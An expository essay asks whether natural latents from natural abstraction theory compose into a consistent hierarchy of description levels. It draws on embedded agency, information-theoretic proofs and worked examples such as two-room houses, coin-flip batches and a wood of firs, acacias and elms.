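# Whether natural abstractions compose into a consistent hierarchy of description levels

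## Why an agent smaller than its world needs several levels of description

Natural abstraction theory is a body of mathematical work on how minds summarise the world and why different minds so often settle on the same summaries. Its central object is the natural latent, a single variable that accounts for everything a set of observed variables share and that an observer can work out from any one of them. The usual example is the temperature of a gas. An observer can work it out from any small region of the gas, and once the observer knows it, the details of one region give no further information about the details of another.

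One summary of this kind is rarely enough. A doctor thinks about a patient's fever, white blood cells and the molecules in an antibiotic, and relies on these descriptions to fit together. Even if individual natural latents exist, they may not compose into a consistent hierarchy, with molecules at the bottom, cells and organisms above them and societies at the top.

### The agent inside the world

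An agent that is part of its world is too small to hold a complete model of it, and the need for several levels of description starts from this limit. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside, through a controller, and can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might turn out to be playing. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to change. She must therefore be smaller than that world, and she cannot store even one accurate and detailed hypothesis about how it works.

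The text edition of the chapter *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both researchers worked, lists what an agent larger than its environment can do. It can hold an exact model of the environment, think through the consequences of every course of action and, where it is uncertain, keep every possible version of the environment in mind at once. An embedded agent can't do any of this straightforwardly, partly because a complete model of its environment would include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself.

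In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) treat the world as something like Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends only on its neighbours. The agent is a pattern that occupies a finite part of the grid. They prove that the agent's capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal state space, so there are always input-output sequences that it cannot produce. A bigger agent has a higher limit, but there are still sequences it cannot produce. They study agents that never stop learning, and their theorem does not establish which smaller description an agent ought to use.

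An agent smaller than its world could in principle have the right theory of it. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions and still be able to infer the consequences only very approximately. For example, the rules of the Game of Life fit in a few lines, yet someone who knows them perfectly may have no quick way to tell what a large grid will look like after a million steps. An agent in that position cannot use a correct theory of atoms to work out whether a chair will hold a person, so it also needs a model that includes chairs.

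### Models that do not line up

Demski and Garrabrant call models of this sort high-level world models. They also identify the problem of multi-level modelling, which is how to keep several models of the same world at different levels of description and move between them. They picture an agent with several Bayes nets (diagrams of variables and the probabilistic dependencies among them), some more accurate than others. Limited processing power forces the agent to work mostly with the less accurate ones, and it must decide when to switch to a better one. The levels do not correspond perfectly, so the agent must translate between them. The models may also seriously contradict each other. This can be harmless, since everyone understands that high-level models are approximations, or it can mean that one of the models is wrong and needs revision. Demski and Garrabrant offer no rule for telling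 which is the case.

They also hold that standard probabilistic reasoning doesn't account for this very well. They say so in only one sentence, but the reason is easy to supply. Probability theory begins with one joint distribution over all the variables. If atoms and chairs both appear in that distribution, the chair model is what remains after summing over the atoms, so it cannot contradict the atom model. An embedded agent has no such distribution to sum over. It learned about chairs by encountering them and about atoms from a physics course, and the distribution that would join the two is far too large to store.

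A second difficulty is that Bayesian guarantees often assume realizability, meaning that the true world is among the hypotheses to which the agent gives some probability. For an embedded agent, it generally is not. Even without realizability, if the agent gives a hypothesis h the prior probability π(h), its total predictive score never falls behind that of h by more than log₂ 1/π(h) bits, which is 10 bits for a prior of 1 in 1,024. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent may still estimate latent variables (those it posits to explain what it observes) badly and fail to identify causal structure. High-level descriptions consist largely of latent variables, so an agent could predict well and still have its levels wrong.

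Builders of large simulations have run into this problem in practice. A reader commenting under the slide version of *Embedded World-Models* quoted Paul Davis, who studied military models for the research organisation RAND and called the idea of freely plugging complex models together "fatally flawed". The more detailed components were usually built for particular purposes, and they depend on assumptions tied to their original context, some of them unstated.

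Agreement between levels also matters for an agent's values. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, which is why people can keep their values when their theory of physics changes. The exceptions are ontological crises, in which a valued object has no place in the better model.

From 2019 on, John Wentworth proposed approaching these problems through abstraction, by which he meant discarding information about a system while still being able to predict some aspects of it reliably. His early list of open questions included how to use several maps of the same territory together consistently. He described his sequence of posts *Abstraction 2020* as work toward a theory of abstraction suitable for embedded agency, and this research programme led to natural latents.

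### Information in bits

Comparing descriptions requires a measure of how much information one gives about another. Suppose a house has two rooms with a shared thermostat, so both are warm or both are cold. Each room also has its own lamp. Warm and cold are equally likely, each lamp is on half the time, and the thermostat and the two lamps operate independently. Let T be the temperature, X₁ the full state of the first room (its temperature and its lamp), and X₂ the full state of the second.

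The entropy of a variable measures uncertainty about it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For equally likely states, entropy is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the state. The first room has four such states, so H(X₁) = 2 bits, and the second room's entropy is also 2 bits. The two rooms together have eight possible states and an entropy of 3 bits. The total is 3 bits rather than 4 because the shared temperature counts only once.

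Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one variable after an observer learns another. For the two rooms, H(X₁|X₂) = H(X₁,X₂) − H(X₂) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit, because someone who has looked into the second room lacks only the state of the first room's lamp. When H(Y|X) = 0, Y is a function of X. Here H(T|X₁) = 0, because looking into either room reveals the temperature.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses the same quantity to define approximate functions. Y is a function of X to within an error of ε bits when H(Y|X) ≤ ε. If a faulty radiator puts the second room at the wrong temperature one time in a hundred, checking that room's temperature leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the thermostat's setting.

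Mutual information is the amount that two variables share: I(X₁;X₂) = H(X₁) + H(X₂) − H(X₁,X₂) = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit. In the house with working radiators, that one shared bit is the temperature. Once an observer knows T, the rooms have nothing left in common, and the first lamp is no guide to the second. This is conditional independence:

P(x₁,x₂|t) = P(x₁|t) · P(x₂|t), or equivalently I(X₁;X₂|T) = 0

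The error is the mutual information, in bits, that remains after conditioning on T. Wentworth and Lorell define the error more generally, as the divergence between the true distribution and one that factorises exactly, but for two variables the two definitions give the same number.

A coarse-graining is a function that maps many detailed states to one less detailed state. Forgetting the lamps maps the eight states of the house to two and discards 2 of the 3 bits. One could instead forget the temperature and keep the lamps, and entropy alone gives no reason to prefer either choice. The reason to keep the temperature T is that it is exactly the information the rooms share, and either room is enough to determine it. This makes T a natural latent of the pair.

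### Kinds and parts

People use "hierarchy" for two different orderings. A kind hierarchy orders things by generality, as in this fir, firs, trees, plants. A part-whole hierarchy orders things by composition, as in molecules, cells, organisms, societies. A cell is part of an organism, but a fir is a member of the class of trees, not part of it in the same sense.

Smith and Smith (1977) drew the distinction for database design in *Database abstractions*. They separated generalization, which turns a class of objects into a generic object, from aggregation, which turns a relationship between objects into an aggregate object. They proposed that models of the real world should contain both, as two intersecting sets of hierarchies, so that the same thing can have a place in each. Thane Ruthenis's essay *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025) gives the example of a machine. Described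 by composition, the machine has an overall state, two modules and several components, one of which is the interface between the modules. The same components can also be described by kind, as gears and pulleys, with one toothed pulley that counts as both.

The distinction will matter because an observer can learn what a tree is like from a single fir, but would learn nothing about a dog from one of its water molecules, since that molecule is no different from one in a pond.

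Biologists call the part-whole ordering "levels of organization". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) lists the typical levels, from atoms and molecules through cells, tissues, organs and organisms to populations, ecosystems and the biosphere. Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam proposed the best-known strict version in 1958, with six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. In their scheme, things at each level consist entirely of things from the level directly below. Blood is a standard counterexample because it is nominally a tissue, but some of its direct parts, such as water and vitamins, are molecules rather than cells.

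### Five tests of a consistent hierarchy

"Consistent" has several senses, and a hierarchy can be consistent in one but not another. Ten of the two-room houses, arranged in a ring around a green, can show how these senses differ. Each house is warm or cold, and the street as a whole has one variable, K, the number of warm houses. This gives three levels: rooms, houses and the street.

*Nesting* requires each higher-level variable to be a function of the variables one level down. A house's temperature is a function of its rooms' temperatures, and K is a function of the ten house temperatures. Blood violates nesting if the level below contains only cells, because facts about the cells don't determine how much of a vitamin is in the plasma.

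Nesting alone is too easy to satisfy, because a copy of the ten house temperatures labelled "the street level" would qualify. A level also needs content that is not a relabelling of the level below. In the discussion under *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, one participant asked that coarser latents contain some information absent from the finer ones. Taken literally, that conflicts with nesting, because if K is a function of the ten temperatures, the ten together contain all the information in K. A workable requirement compares K with the lower-level variables one at a time and asks that K contain information that no single house does. If the houses are independent and equally likely to be warm or cold, K has an entropy of about 2.7 bits, and learning the state of any one house reduces it by less than 0.1 bits.

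*Predictive agreement* holds when coarse-graining and then predicting gives the same answer as predicting and then coarse-graining. In symbols, if F carries the detailed state x forward one hour and c is the coarse-graining, there must be some high-level rule G with c(F(x)) = G(c(x)) for every x. Suppose a cold house becomes warm within the hour whenever both its neighbours are warm, and nothing else changes. Five warm houses in an unbroken row stay at five, but five warm houses that alternate with cold ones become ten. Both streets start with K = 5, so no rule G that uses only K can predict both outcomes.

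Suppose that the houses share boilers in such a way that the warm ones always form an unbroken row. Every observed street then follows a simple rule: nine warm houses become ten, and any other number stays the same. Predictive agreement holds across all the states that occur. But an agent that decides to "make five houses warm" can choose the five in 252 ways, and if it lights stoves in every other house, all ten end up warm. This violates *interventional agreement*, which requires a high-level action to have the same high-level effect however the agent carries it out at the lower level. Passive observation could not have revealed the failure. For an agent that acts on its world, interventional agreement is the more demanding test and arguably the one that matters.

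The last test concerns *bounded error*. Outside toy examples, all of these properties hold only approximately, and the errors can accumulate across levels. For any three variables, H(Z|X) ≤ H(Z|Y) + H(Y|X), so errors in nesting at worst add up. If each of ten steps upward has the faulty-radiator error of 0.08 bits, the total error is guaranteed only to be below about 0.8 bits, which is nearly worthless if the top variable carries only one bit. The real loss can be smaller. When a single bit passes through ten steps, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of flipping it, the uncertainty at the end is about 0.44 bits, which is still a large loss. Wentworth and Lorell's proofs also combine approximate conditions by summing the errors. A tall hierarchy therefore needs either errors that shrink at higher levels or some mechanism that corrects them.

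Emmy cannot apply these tests herself, because each refers to the true distribution over detailed states or to the true low-level dynamics, and an embedded agent has neither. A commenter under *Embedded World-Models* objected more generally that theories of ideal reasoning get their content from a vantage point above the agents they are used to judge, so no real agent can carry out what they add. Demski and Garrabrant had already answered that a theory need not be something anyone would run, provided that it explains a phenomenon that also appears in things people do run. For levels of description, this answer seems adequate only in part. The tests can settle whether the world contains a consistent hierarchy, but not how a small agent would find it or notice that it had found the wrong one.

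The theorems in *Natural Latents* concern one set of observed variables at a time, and Wentworth and Lorell state explicitly that a given set need not have a natural latent. For each of the ten houses on the street, the theorems identify the house's temperature as the right summary of its two rooms. They do not cover K or specify how it should relate to the ten temperatures, how it should change from hour to hour, or what should happen when someone lights a stove. The question is whether natural latents, or the constructions researchers have since built around them, can supply a stack of levels that passes these tests, or only isolated summaries that are well justified but not connected to one another.

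## How a natural latent summarises one set of variables

Natural latents grew out of an observation in Wentworth's 2020 post *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* that people usually discard information that stops mattering a short distance away. Someone who types 4+3 into a Python shell thinks about the two numbers and not the exact voltages in the processor, because those voltages affect anything more than a few microns away only through the numbers they encode. An astronomer calculating the Sun's path can treat other stars as points, because at that range only each star's total mass and centre of mass matter.

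Wentworth turned this into a condition. Take a variable Xᵢ, decide which other variables count as nearby, and let f(Xᵢ) be a summary of Xᵢ. The summary is good enough if

P(x_far | f(xᵢ)) = P(x_far | xᵢ)

so that anyone predicting the far-away variables loses nothing by keeping f(Xᵢ) and forgetting the rest. He also wrote down a version for actions, in which setting f(Xᵢ) to some value must have the same distant effects however one fills in the details. That is close to interventional agreement. The later theorems on natural latents build only on the predictive version.

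### The Telephone Theorem

The 2020 condition does not specify what kind of thing the summary f will be. Wentworth's answer, in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), starts from the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Call the original message M₀ and the later versions M₁, M₂ and so on, each depending only on the one before. The mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) never increases with n and is never negative, so it approaches a limit. Near that limit, each step loses almost no information about M₀, so any information that the later steps do not pass on almost perfectly is eventually lost. If the message is a single bit and each player has a 1 per cent chance of flipping it, only about 0.01 bits of information about the original remain after a hundred players.

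Perfect transmission requires a deterministic constraint between neighbouring messages. There must be functions f and g with

f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

and everything Mₙ reveals about M₀ must pass through f(Mₙ). The proof is short. Let f(m) be the probability distribution over M₀ for someone who has heard Mₙ = m, and let g do the same for Mₙ₊₁. If the step loses no information about M₀, the two distributions agree for every pair of messages that can occur together, and this agreement is itself the constraint. In the party game, the length of the message might be such a quantity even when the words are long gone.

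In a physical system, the "players" can be nested boundaries around a source, such as layers of air around a hot toaster, or snapshots of a box of gas at successive times. Between snapshots, collisions scramble the molecules' positions and velocities, but the energy, number of molecules and volume stay the same. These are the quantities physicists use to describe a gas.

The constraint only needs to become exact in the limit. Wentworth's example is a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match it, each with a small independent error, discards the original, then does the same with each copy, and so on. No piece exactly matches the one it was copied from, but the average length in one generation gets closer and closer to the average in the next, because the errors increasingly cancel. Even after many generations, the current pieces together give as good an estimate of the original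 length as a single direct copy would.

A reader's comment under the post calls the mathematics nearly tautological, because it is enough to remember the conditional distribution of M₀, and uncertainty about M₀ cannot grow indefinitely. The commenter adds that the theorem gives no method for finding conserved quantities such as temperature, and that it fixes one source M₀, whereas an agent wants a summary that works for many distant things. Both points seem right. The later work kept the deterministic constraint, which turned out to need neither a chain nor a notion of distance.

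### Mediation and redundancy

A natural latent applies the same idea to any list of variables X₁, …, Xₙ. Wentworth and Lorell define it by two conditions on a latent Λ. *Mediation* requires the variables to be independent of each other once an observer knows Λ:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | λ) = P(x₁|λ) · … · P(xₙ|λ)

For two variables the error ε_med is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), and for longer lists it is the corresponding divergence. *Redundancy* requires every single variable to determine Λ:

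Λ = fⱼ(Xⱼ) for every j, or approximately H(Λ|Xⱼ) ≤ ε_red

A natural latent must carry enough information to satisfy mediation, but not so much that it fails redundancy. In the two-room house, the temperature T together with the state of the first lamp is a mediator, since it accounts for everything the rooms share. It fails redundancy because the second room gives no clue about the first lamp. A constant satisfies redundancy trivially but fails mediation, while T without the lamp satisfies both conditions.

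Wentworth and Lorell's first version of the theory, from December 2023, had a weaker redundancy condition. It required only that each variable add little information about Λ once the other is known, so that I(Λ;X₁|X₂) and I(Λ;X₂|X₁) are both small. This allows latents that include irrelevant noise. For example, if the bias of a coin is a natural latent over some flips, then so is the bias combined with the rainfall in Honolulu on 7 April 2033. The 2025 definition rules out this combined latent because no number of coin flips determines the rainfall.

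### A mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem concerns two latents over the same variables. If Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′, with error

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Suppose there are two rooms, and either one is enough to work out Λ′. The rooms then share the information in Λ′. Λ contains all the information they share, so it is also enough to work out Λ′.

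Wentworth and Lorell prove this by manipulating diagrams. *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a post written in response to their paper, replaces the diagrams with a few lines of information theory. One argument of that type starts by splitting the uncertainty that remains about Λ′:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁,Λ)

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X₁), because extra knowledge never increases entropy on average, and redundancy limits that to ε_red. The other term can only grow if X₂ joins Λ′, and the chain rule then gives

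I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|X₂,Λ) ≤ ε_med + H(Λ′|X₂) ≤ ε_med + ε_red

Adding the two pieces gives the bound. The redundancy error counts twice because the argument uses each variable once to determine Λ′. The argument needs only two variables, so with a longer list it is enough that at least two of them each determine Λ′.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. By the theorem, every other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator, and it determines every other redundant latent, which makes it the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same variables therefore determine each other, so they differ only in how they label the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. In the approximate case, each leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about the other.

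Wentworth and Lorell apply this mainly to translation between minds. Alice and Bob have different models that make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each model has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. She has that guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. The "only if" holds because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his mediator, so her latent must be a function of each. The requirement that Alice's latent mediate rules out a constant, which is a function of any latent but carries no information about X₁ or X₂.

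### When an exact natural latent exists

Many sets of variables have no natural latent. Two variables X₁ and X₂ have an exact natural latent if and only if they meet two conditions. Exact redundancy requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, the same kind of deterministic constraint as in the Telephone Theorem. Exact mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given the value that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) share.

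The table illustrates this with the joint probabilities for the two-room house. Its rows are states of the first room and its columns are states of the second.

| | Warm, lamp on | Warm, lamp off | Cold, lamp on | Cold, lamp off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warm, lamp on** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Warm, lamp off** | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Cold, lamp on** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| **Cold, lamp off** | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

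The possible states fall into two blocks with zeros everywhere else, and the natural latent is the name of the block.

Information theorists had studied this structure since the 1970s. Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much randomness two people could each extract separately from correlated sources X and Y and be sure of agreeing on. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) gives the standard definition of Gács-Körner common information:

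C_GK(X,Y) = max H(f(X)), over all f and g with f(X) = g(Y) with probability 1

This is the entropy of the largest exactly redundant latent, and it cannot exceed the mutual information. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) explains that it is zero unless the table of probabilities has a block structure, and that it equals the mutual information only if X and Y are independent within each block, which is the condition for an exact natural latent. In the house example, both quantities are 1 bit.

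Aaron Wyner's common information is the smallest I(W;X,Y) over all W that make X and Y conditionally independent. It therefore measures the information in the least informative mediator, and it can never be less than the mutual information. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) states that it equals the mutual information under exactly the same condition. For most pairs of variables, the smallest mediator contains more information than the largest redundant latent. An exact natural latent exists when the two amounts are equal.

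Csirmaz's proof also shows how the 2023 and 2025 definitions relate in the exact case. It uses the quantities I(X;Z|Y), I(Y;Z|X) and I(X;Y|Z), which are the three errors in the 2023 definition when a third variable Z is the latent. If the first two are zero, Z has the same distribution in every possible cell of a given row, and likewise for a given column. If steps along rows and columns connect all the possible cells, Z has the same distribution in all of them and carries no information about X or Y. So even under the weaker 2023 definition, the latent can only be the name of the block, perhaps with noise added.

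A small change in the probabilities can destroy an exact natural latent. The faulty radiator in the second room turns all the zeros in the table into small positive numbers, which merges the blocks and drops the Gács-Körner information from 1 bit to 0. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) contrasts this discontinuity with Wyner's measure, which changes smoothly. The thermostat's setting is still an excellent summary of the two rooms, with no mediation error and a redundancy error of 0.08 bits. Without error terms, the theory would exclude this summary and nearly everything else in the physical world.

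The relation between the two definitions is much harder to establish when errors are allowed. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell posted *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". A stochastic latent meets the 2023 conditions and may contain noise, while a deterministic latent is a function of the variables. Their proof turned the first into the second through a series of steps, each supposed to multiply the error by only a small factor. Alfred and Jeremy report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they worked through the proof for about 20 hours before finding a fatal flaw in one step. In August 2026, *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* gave a new proof. Stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to look for in data, as sets of three variables in which each one mediates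 between the other two, and the theorem guarantees that a deterministic summary exists whenever such a set is found.

A comment under the 2026 post explains why such a bound has to add the errors together. A noisy latent can in effect randomise between two different summaries, giving a result between the two, which a deterministic latent can't do. So if a deterministic latent has to mediate at least as well as the noisy one, no fixed multiple of the noisy latent's redundancy error will always be enough to bound its own.

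### Two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches of flips are X₁ and X₂. The bias is Λ, and it mediates exactly between the batches because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is Λ′.

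The first batch determines its own median exactly, and a direct calculation shows that the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. A rough estimate agrees. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only if the bias lies between about 0.47 and 0.53. That range has a prior probability of 6 per cent, and the uncertainty within it is about one bit, which gives roughly 0.06 bits overall. With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero.

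The example illustrates the theorem, but the median is not itself a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and about 2.9 bits of dependence remain between them once the first median is known. The bias is a better candidate, but it is a real number that no finite run of flips determines exactly, so it has to be rounded to pass the 2025 redundancy condition. If the rounding is fine, the two batches often give different values, and if it is coarse, some of the shared information is left unexplained.

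Under the 2023 condition, the bias doesn't need to be rounded, but its redundancy error is about half a bit however long the batches are. This is because doubling the number of flips adds about half a bit of information about the bias, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from a million to two million. Longer batches therefore reduce the error only as a fraction of the information they share, which grows slowly with batch length.

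An error in bits means little unless it is compared with the amount of information the variables share. Wentworth and Lorell give two single flips of a coin of unknown bias as a case with no good natural latent, because one flip is too little data to identify the bias. Yet on Carol's assumptions the two flips share only about 0.08 bits, so a constant has an error of only 0.08 bits even though it captures none of the information they share.

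Wentworth and Lorell also warn against replacing an uncertain estimate with an exact count. Someone who knows the exact frequencies over 1,000 rolls of a die and has seen 999 of the rolls can work out the last one. Conditioning on the frequencies therefore makes the rolls dependent, which conditioning on the die's bias does not, and both of the 2023 conditions fail. The bounds also get worse as the number of variables grows, so they recommend grouping many small observations into two large ones. For example, two batches of 500 rolls make a much better set of variables than 1,000 single rolls.

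### The temperature of a gas

A gas at equilibrium in a fixed container is a physical example similar to the coin. The variables are the detailed states of separate chunks of gas, each much smaller than the container but still containing an enormous number of molecules. The temperature is approximately redundant, because any one chunk is enough to estimate it very precisely. It is also approximately a mediator, because collisions scramble almost everything else that distant chunks might share. Adjacent chunks share more than the temperature, because they exchange molecules and push on each other. If the pressure is also unknown, the natural latent is pressure and temperature together.

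The complete history of all the molecules lying between two chunks is also a mediator, so by the theorem it must determine the temperature. Whether the gas is above 50°C is a redundant latent, so the temperature determines it. The variables can also be the states of a system at separated times instead of separated chunks, with a slowly changing quantity as the latent, provided everything else changes fast.

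Wentworth and Lorell present the gas as an intuitive case, without a proof or an error figure. The physics behind it is uncontroversial. But temperature is a real number, and estimating it from one chunk of gas involves some error, just as estimating the bias from one batch does, so the same question about rounding arises.

### What the theorems take as given

The theorems assume a joint probability distribution over the observed variables. An embedded agent might have such a distribution for two rooms or two batches of coin flips, but not for the whole world.

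For translation between agents, the theorems also require Alice and Bob to assign exactly the same probability to every possible observation. The results tolerate errors in mediation and redundancy, but they can fail if the agents' predictions differ even slightly. Wentworth acknowledged this in the discussion of the paper and pointed to a version based on the length of computer programs as a partial workaround.

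Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents can agree, or will converge, on some way of dividing what they observe into variables X₁ and X₂. This is the assumption that matters most for a hierarchy. They usually picture a separation in space or time, but the mathematics accepts any division, and the natural latent depends on which one is chosen, even when the system and its probabilities stay the same. The house, for example, has two temperature readings and two lamps. If they are divided by room, the natural latent is the temperature. If one variable holds both temperature readings and the other holds both lamps, the variables are independent and the natural latent is a constant, which carries no information about the temperature.

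Choosing the variables is a mild problem for a gas, because almost any choice of well-separated chunks leads to the same temperature. Wentworth and Lorell expect that to be typical, though they have no theorem on how typical it is. A reviewer of the 2023 version listed among its limitations that the theory does not explain how to pick out the variables from a general stream of data. This problem recurs at every level of a hierarchy, because a natural latent is defined only for variables that have already been chosen. Someone has to divide tissue into cells before asking what the cells share, and divide a population into organisms before asking what the organisms share.

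### No theorem about levels

Each theorem in the 2025 paper applies to a single list of variables. The paper comes closest to relating different levels of description in a remark on scientific theories. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory adds latents that explain all the interactions between those parts, then any natural latent in the old theory is a function of the new theory's latents. For example, Newton's concepts would have to be functions of the latents in general relativity, to the extent that his concepts were natural latents over the relevant observations.

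This guarantee relates two explanations of the same two observables. It resembles nesting, but molecules, cells and organisms summarise different things. Predictive agreement follows only when X₁ and X₂ are earlier and later states of one system, and the theorems don't cover interventions.

In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth suggested that all the natural abstractions in an environment fit into one "global ontology", of which each agent's concepts are an estimated part. He labelled that section as unfinished ideas, and the 2025 paper contains no theorem of that kind. One can apply the definition again, using the temperatures of the ten houses on the street as the new variables, but if the houses are independent, the natural latent over those temperatures is a constant.

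## What follows when natural latents are taken of natural latents

Unlike the ten houses, kinds of things often have something in common that a second natural latent can capture. Thane Ruthenis gives the example of trees. Someone who studies a single fir learns a lot about other firs but less about acacias, because firs share some features that other trees lack. Ruthenis argues that the set of all trees therefore has no natural latent. Each species does have one, and the variables "fir", "acacia" and "elm" have a natural latent of their own, which is "tree". He calls this a second-order natural latent, meaning a natural latent of variables that are themselves natural latents. The same step can be repeated to reach "plant" and then "living thing".

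A small wood of two firs, two acacias and two elms illustrates the levels, with each tree described by 9 bits. Two bits, G, describe trees in general and are the same for all six. Two more describe the species: F for firs, A for acacias and E for elms. The other five are the tree's own, so the first fir is X₁ = (G, F, U₁). The observer knows which trees are firs but not yet what firs are like, so every bit starts out as an independent fair coin flip.

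| Variables | Largest redundant latent | Smallest mediator | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two firs | 4 bits | 4 bits | (G, F) |
| One fir and one acacia | 2 bits | 2 bits | G |
| All six trees | 2 bits | 8 bits | none |
| The three species latents | 2 bits | 2 bits | G |

G is the only information that all six trees reveal, so a redundant latent over them has at most 2 bits. But even given G, the two firs still share F. To make all six trees independent, a latent must contain G, F, A and E, which is 8 bits, and a single tree reveals only 4 of them. One level up, the species latents are (G, F), (G, A) and (G, E). Each contains G, and they are independent given G, so G is a natural latent over them.

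The arrangement also saves memory, which matters to an agent smaller than its world. Storing the six trees separately takes 54 bits, while storing each shared piece once takes 38. With a hundred trees of each species, the totals are 2,700 and 1,508 bits.

Ruthenis adds a case in which the observer has only seen firs. That observer's concept of a tree contains all 4 bits of (G, F). Two of those bits contain all the information about trees in general, but the observer can't tell which two until they see an acacia, which doesn't match the other two.

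Ruthenis sketched this without theorems. The results below are not in Wentworth and Lorell's paper either, but each is a short deduction from their theorems and the ordinary rules for entropy.

### Errors on the way up

Redundancy passes from one level to the next. A fir reveals (G, F), and (G, F) reveals G, so a fir reveals G. Suppose the steps are only approximate. Let X be any bottom variable, Λ₁ the latent of its group, Λ₂ the latent over a set of variables that includes Λ₁, and so on up to Λₖ. Then

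H(Λₖ|X) ≤ H(Λ₁|X) + H(Λ₂|Λ₁) + … + H(Λₖ|Λₖ₋₁)

so the errors at most add. This is the inequality for errors in nesting again, applied once per level. Wentworth and Lorell prove a lemma in their appendix that does the same job for mediation. If Y is a function of X to within ε bits, one can attach Y to X in any diagram of independence conditions, and the diagram's error grows by at most ε.

A stack of natural latents therefore more than satisfies the nesting test, because any single variable at any lower level determines the top one.

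In the exact case, entropy can never rise from one level to the next, because if one fir determines G, then G contains no information that the fir lacks. In this example, entropy falls from 9 bits for a tree to 4 for a species and 2 for trees in general. The error bound grows with each level. With half a bit of error at each of four levels, it reaches 2 bits, which is all the information in G, so the bound guarantees nothing. The number of warm houses on the street, K, can't arise this way because no single house determines it.

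An observer also can't always reduce a higher-level error by collecting more data at the bottom. Suppose the trees of some country are either mostly evergreen or mostly deciduous, with equal probability, and each species independently follows the majority with probability 0.9. An observer who has examined a million firs knows whether firs are evergreen, but still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Another million firs won't reduce it, because all the firs together count as one species. Observing five species would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.04 bits.

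The remedy of grouping small observations into large batches is more limited at higher levels, because there are fewer variables to combine. At the second level, the batches consist of species, and there are fewer species than trees and fewer broad classes of plant than species.

### When the levels collapse into one

The second deduction concerns the opposite case, in which a single natural latent Λ covers all the bottom variables. Every variable determines Λ, and the variables are independent given Λ. Both conditions also hold within any group of at least two variables, so Λ is a natural latent over that group. By the uniqueness theorem, the group's natural latent can only be Λ under another label. The second level therefore consists of copies of Λ, whose natural latent is again Λ, so the hierarchy has one level however the variables are grouped.

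For example, if we divide the chunks of a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container into a left half and a right half, the natural latent of each half is the temperature, and so is the natural latent of those two latents. The argument still holds with small errors, since leaving variables out never increases the mediation error. If Λ and the group's latent each have a mediation error of at most ε_med and a redundancy error of at most ε_red, each determines the other to within ε_med + 2ε_red.

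If different groups of bottom variables have different natural latents, the bottom variables as a whole therefore have none. Distinct levels appear only when no single summary works for all the bottom variables.

Two cylinders of gas separated by a movable, insulating wall give a physical example with two levels. At equilibrium, the cylinders have the same pressure but can have different temperatures. Distant chunks of gas within each cylinder share the pressure and that cylinder's temperature. If neither temperature gives any information about the other once the pressure is known, the pressure is a second-order natural latent over the two cylinders. If the wall is metal instead, the temperatures equalise too, so both cylinders have the same natural latent and the second level disappears.

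With approximate latents, the number of levels depends on how much error the observer will accept. As a summary of all six trees, G has no redundancy error and a mediation error of 6 bits, 2 for each species. If each species contributed only a hundredth of a bit, G would be close to natural over the whole wood and the species level would hardly be worth keeping. An observer could set a tolerance, split the trees into groups until each group has a latent whose errors are within that tolerance, and repeat this on the latents. But the theory doesn't specify the tolerance, so two observers could count different numbers of levels in the same wood.

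### When groups share more than their latents do

A second-order latent summarises what the group latents share, but an agent usually wants more than this. For example, someone who has seen the firs and is about to see the acacias wants to know everything they can learn about the acacias from the firs, and the group latents may omit some of that information.

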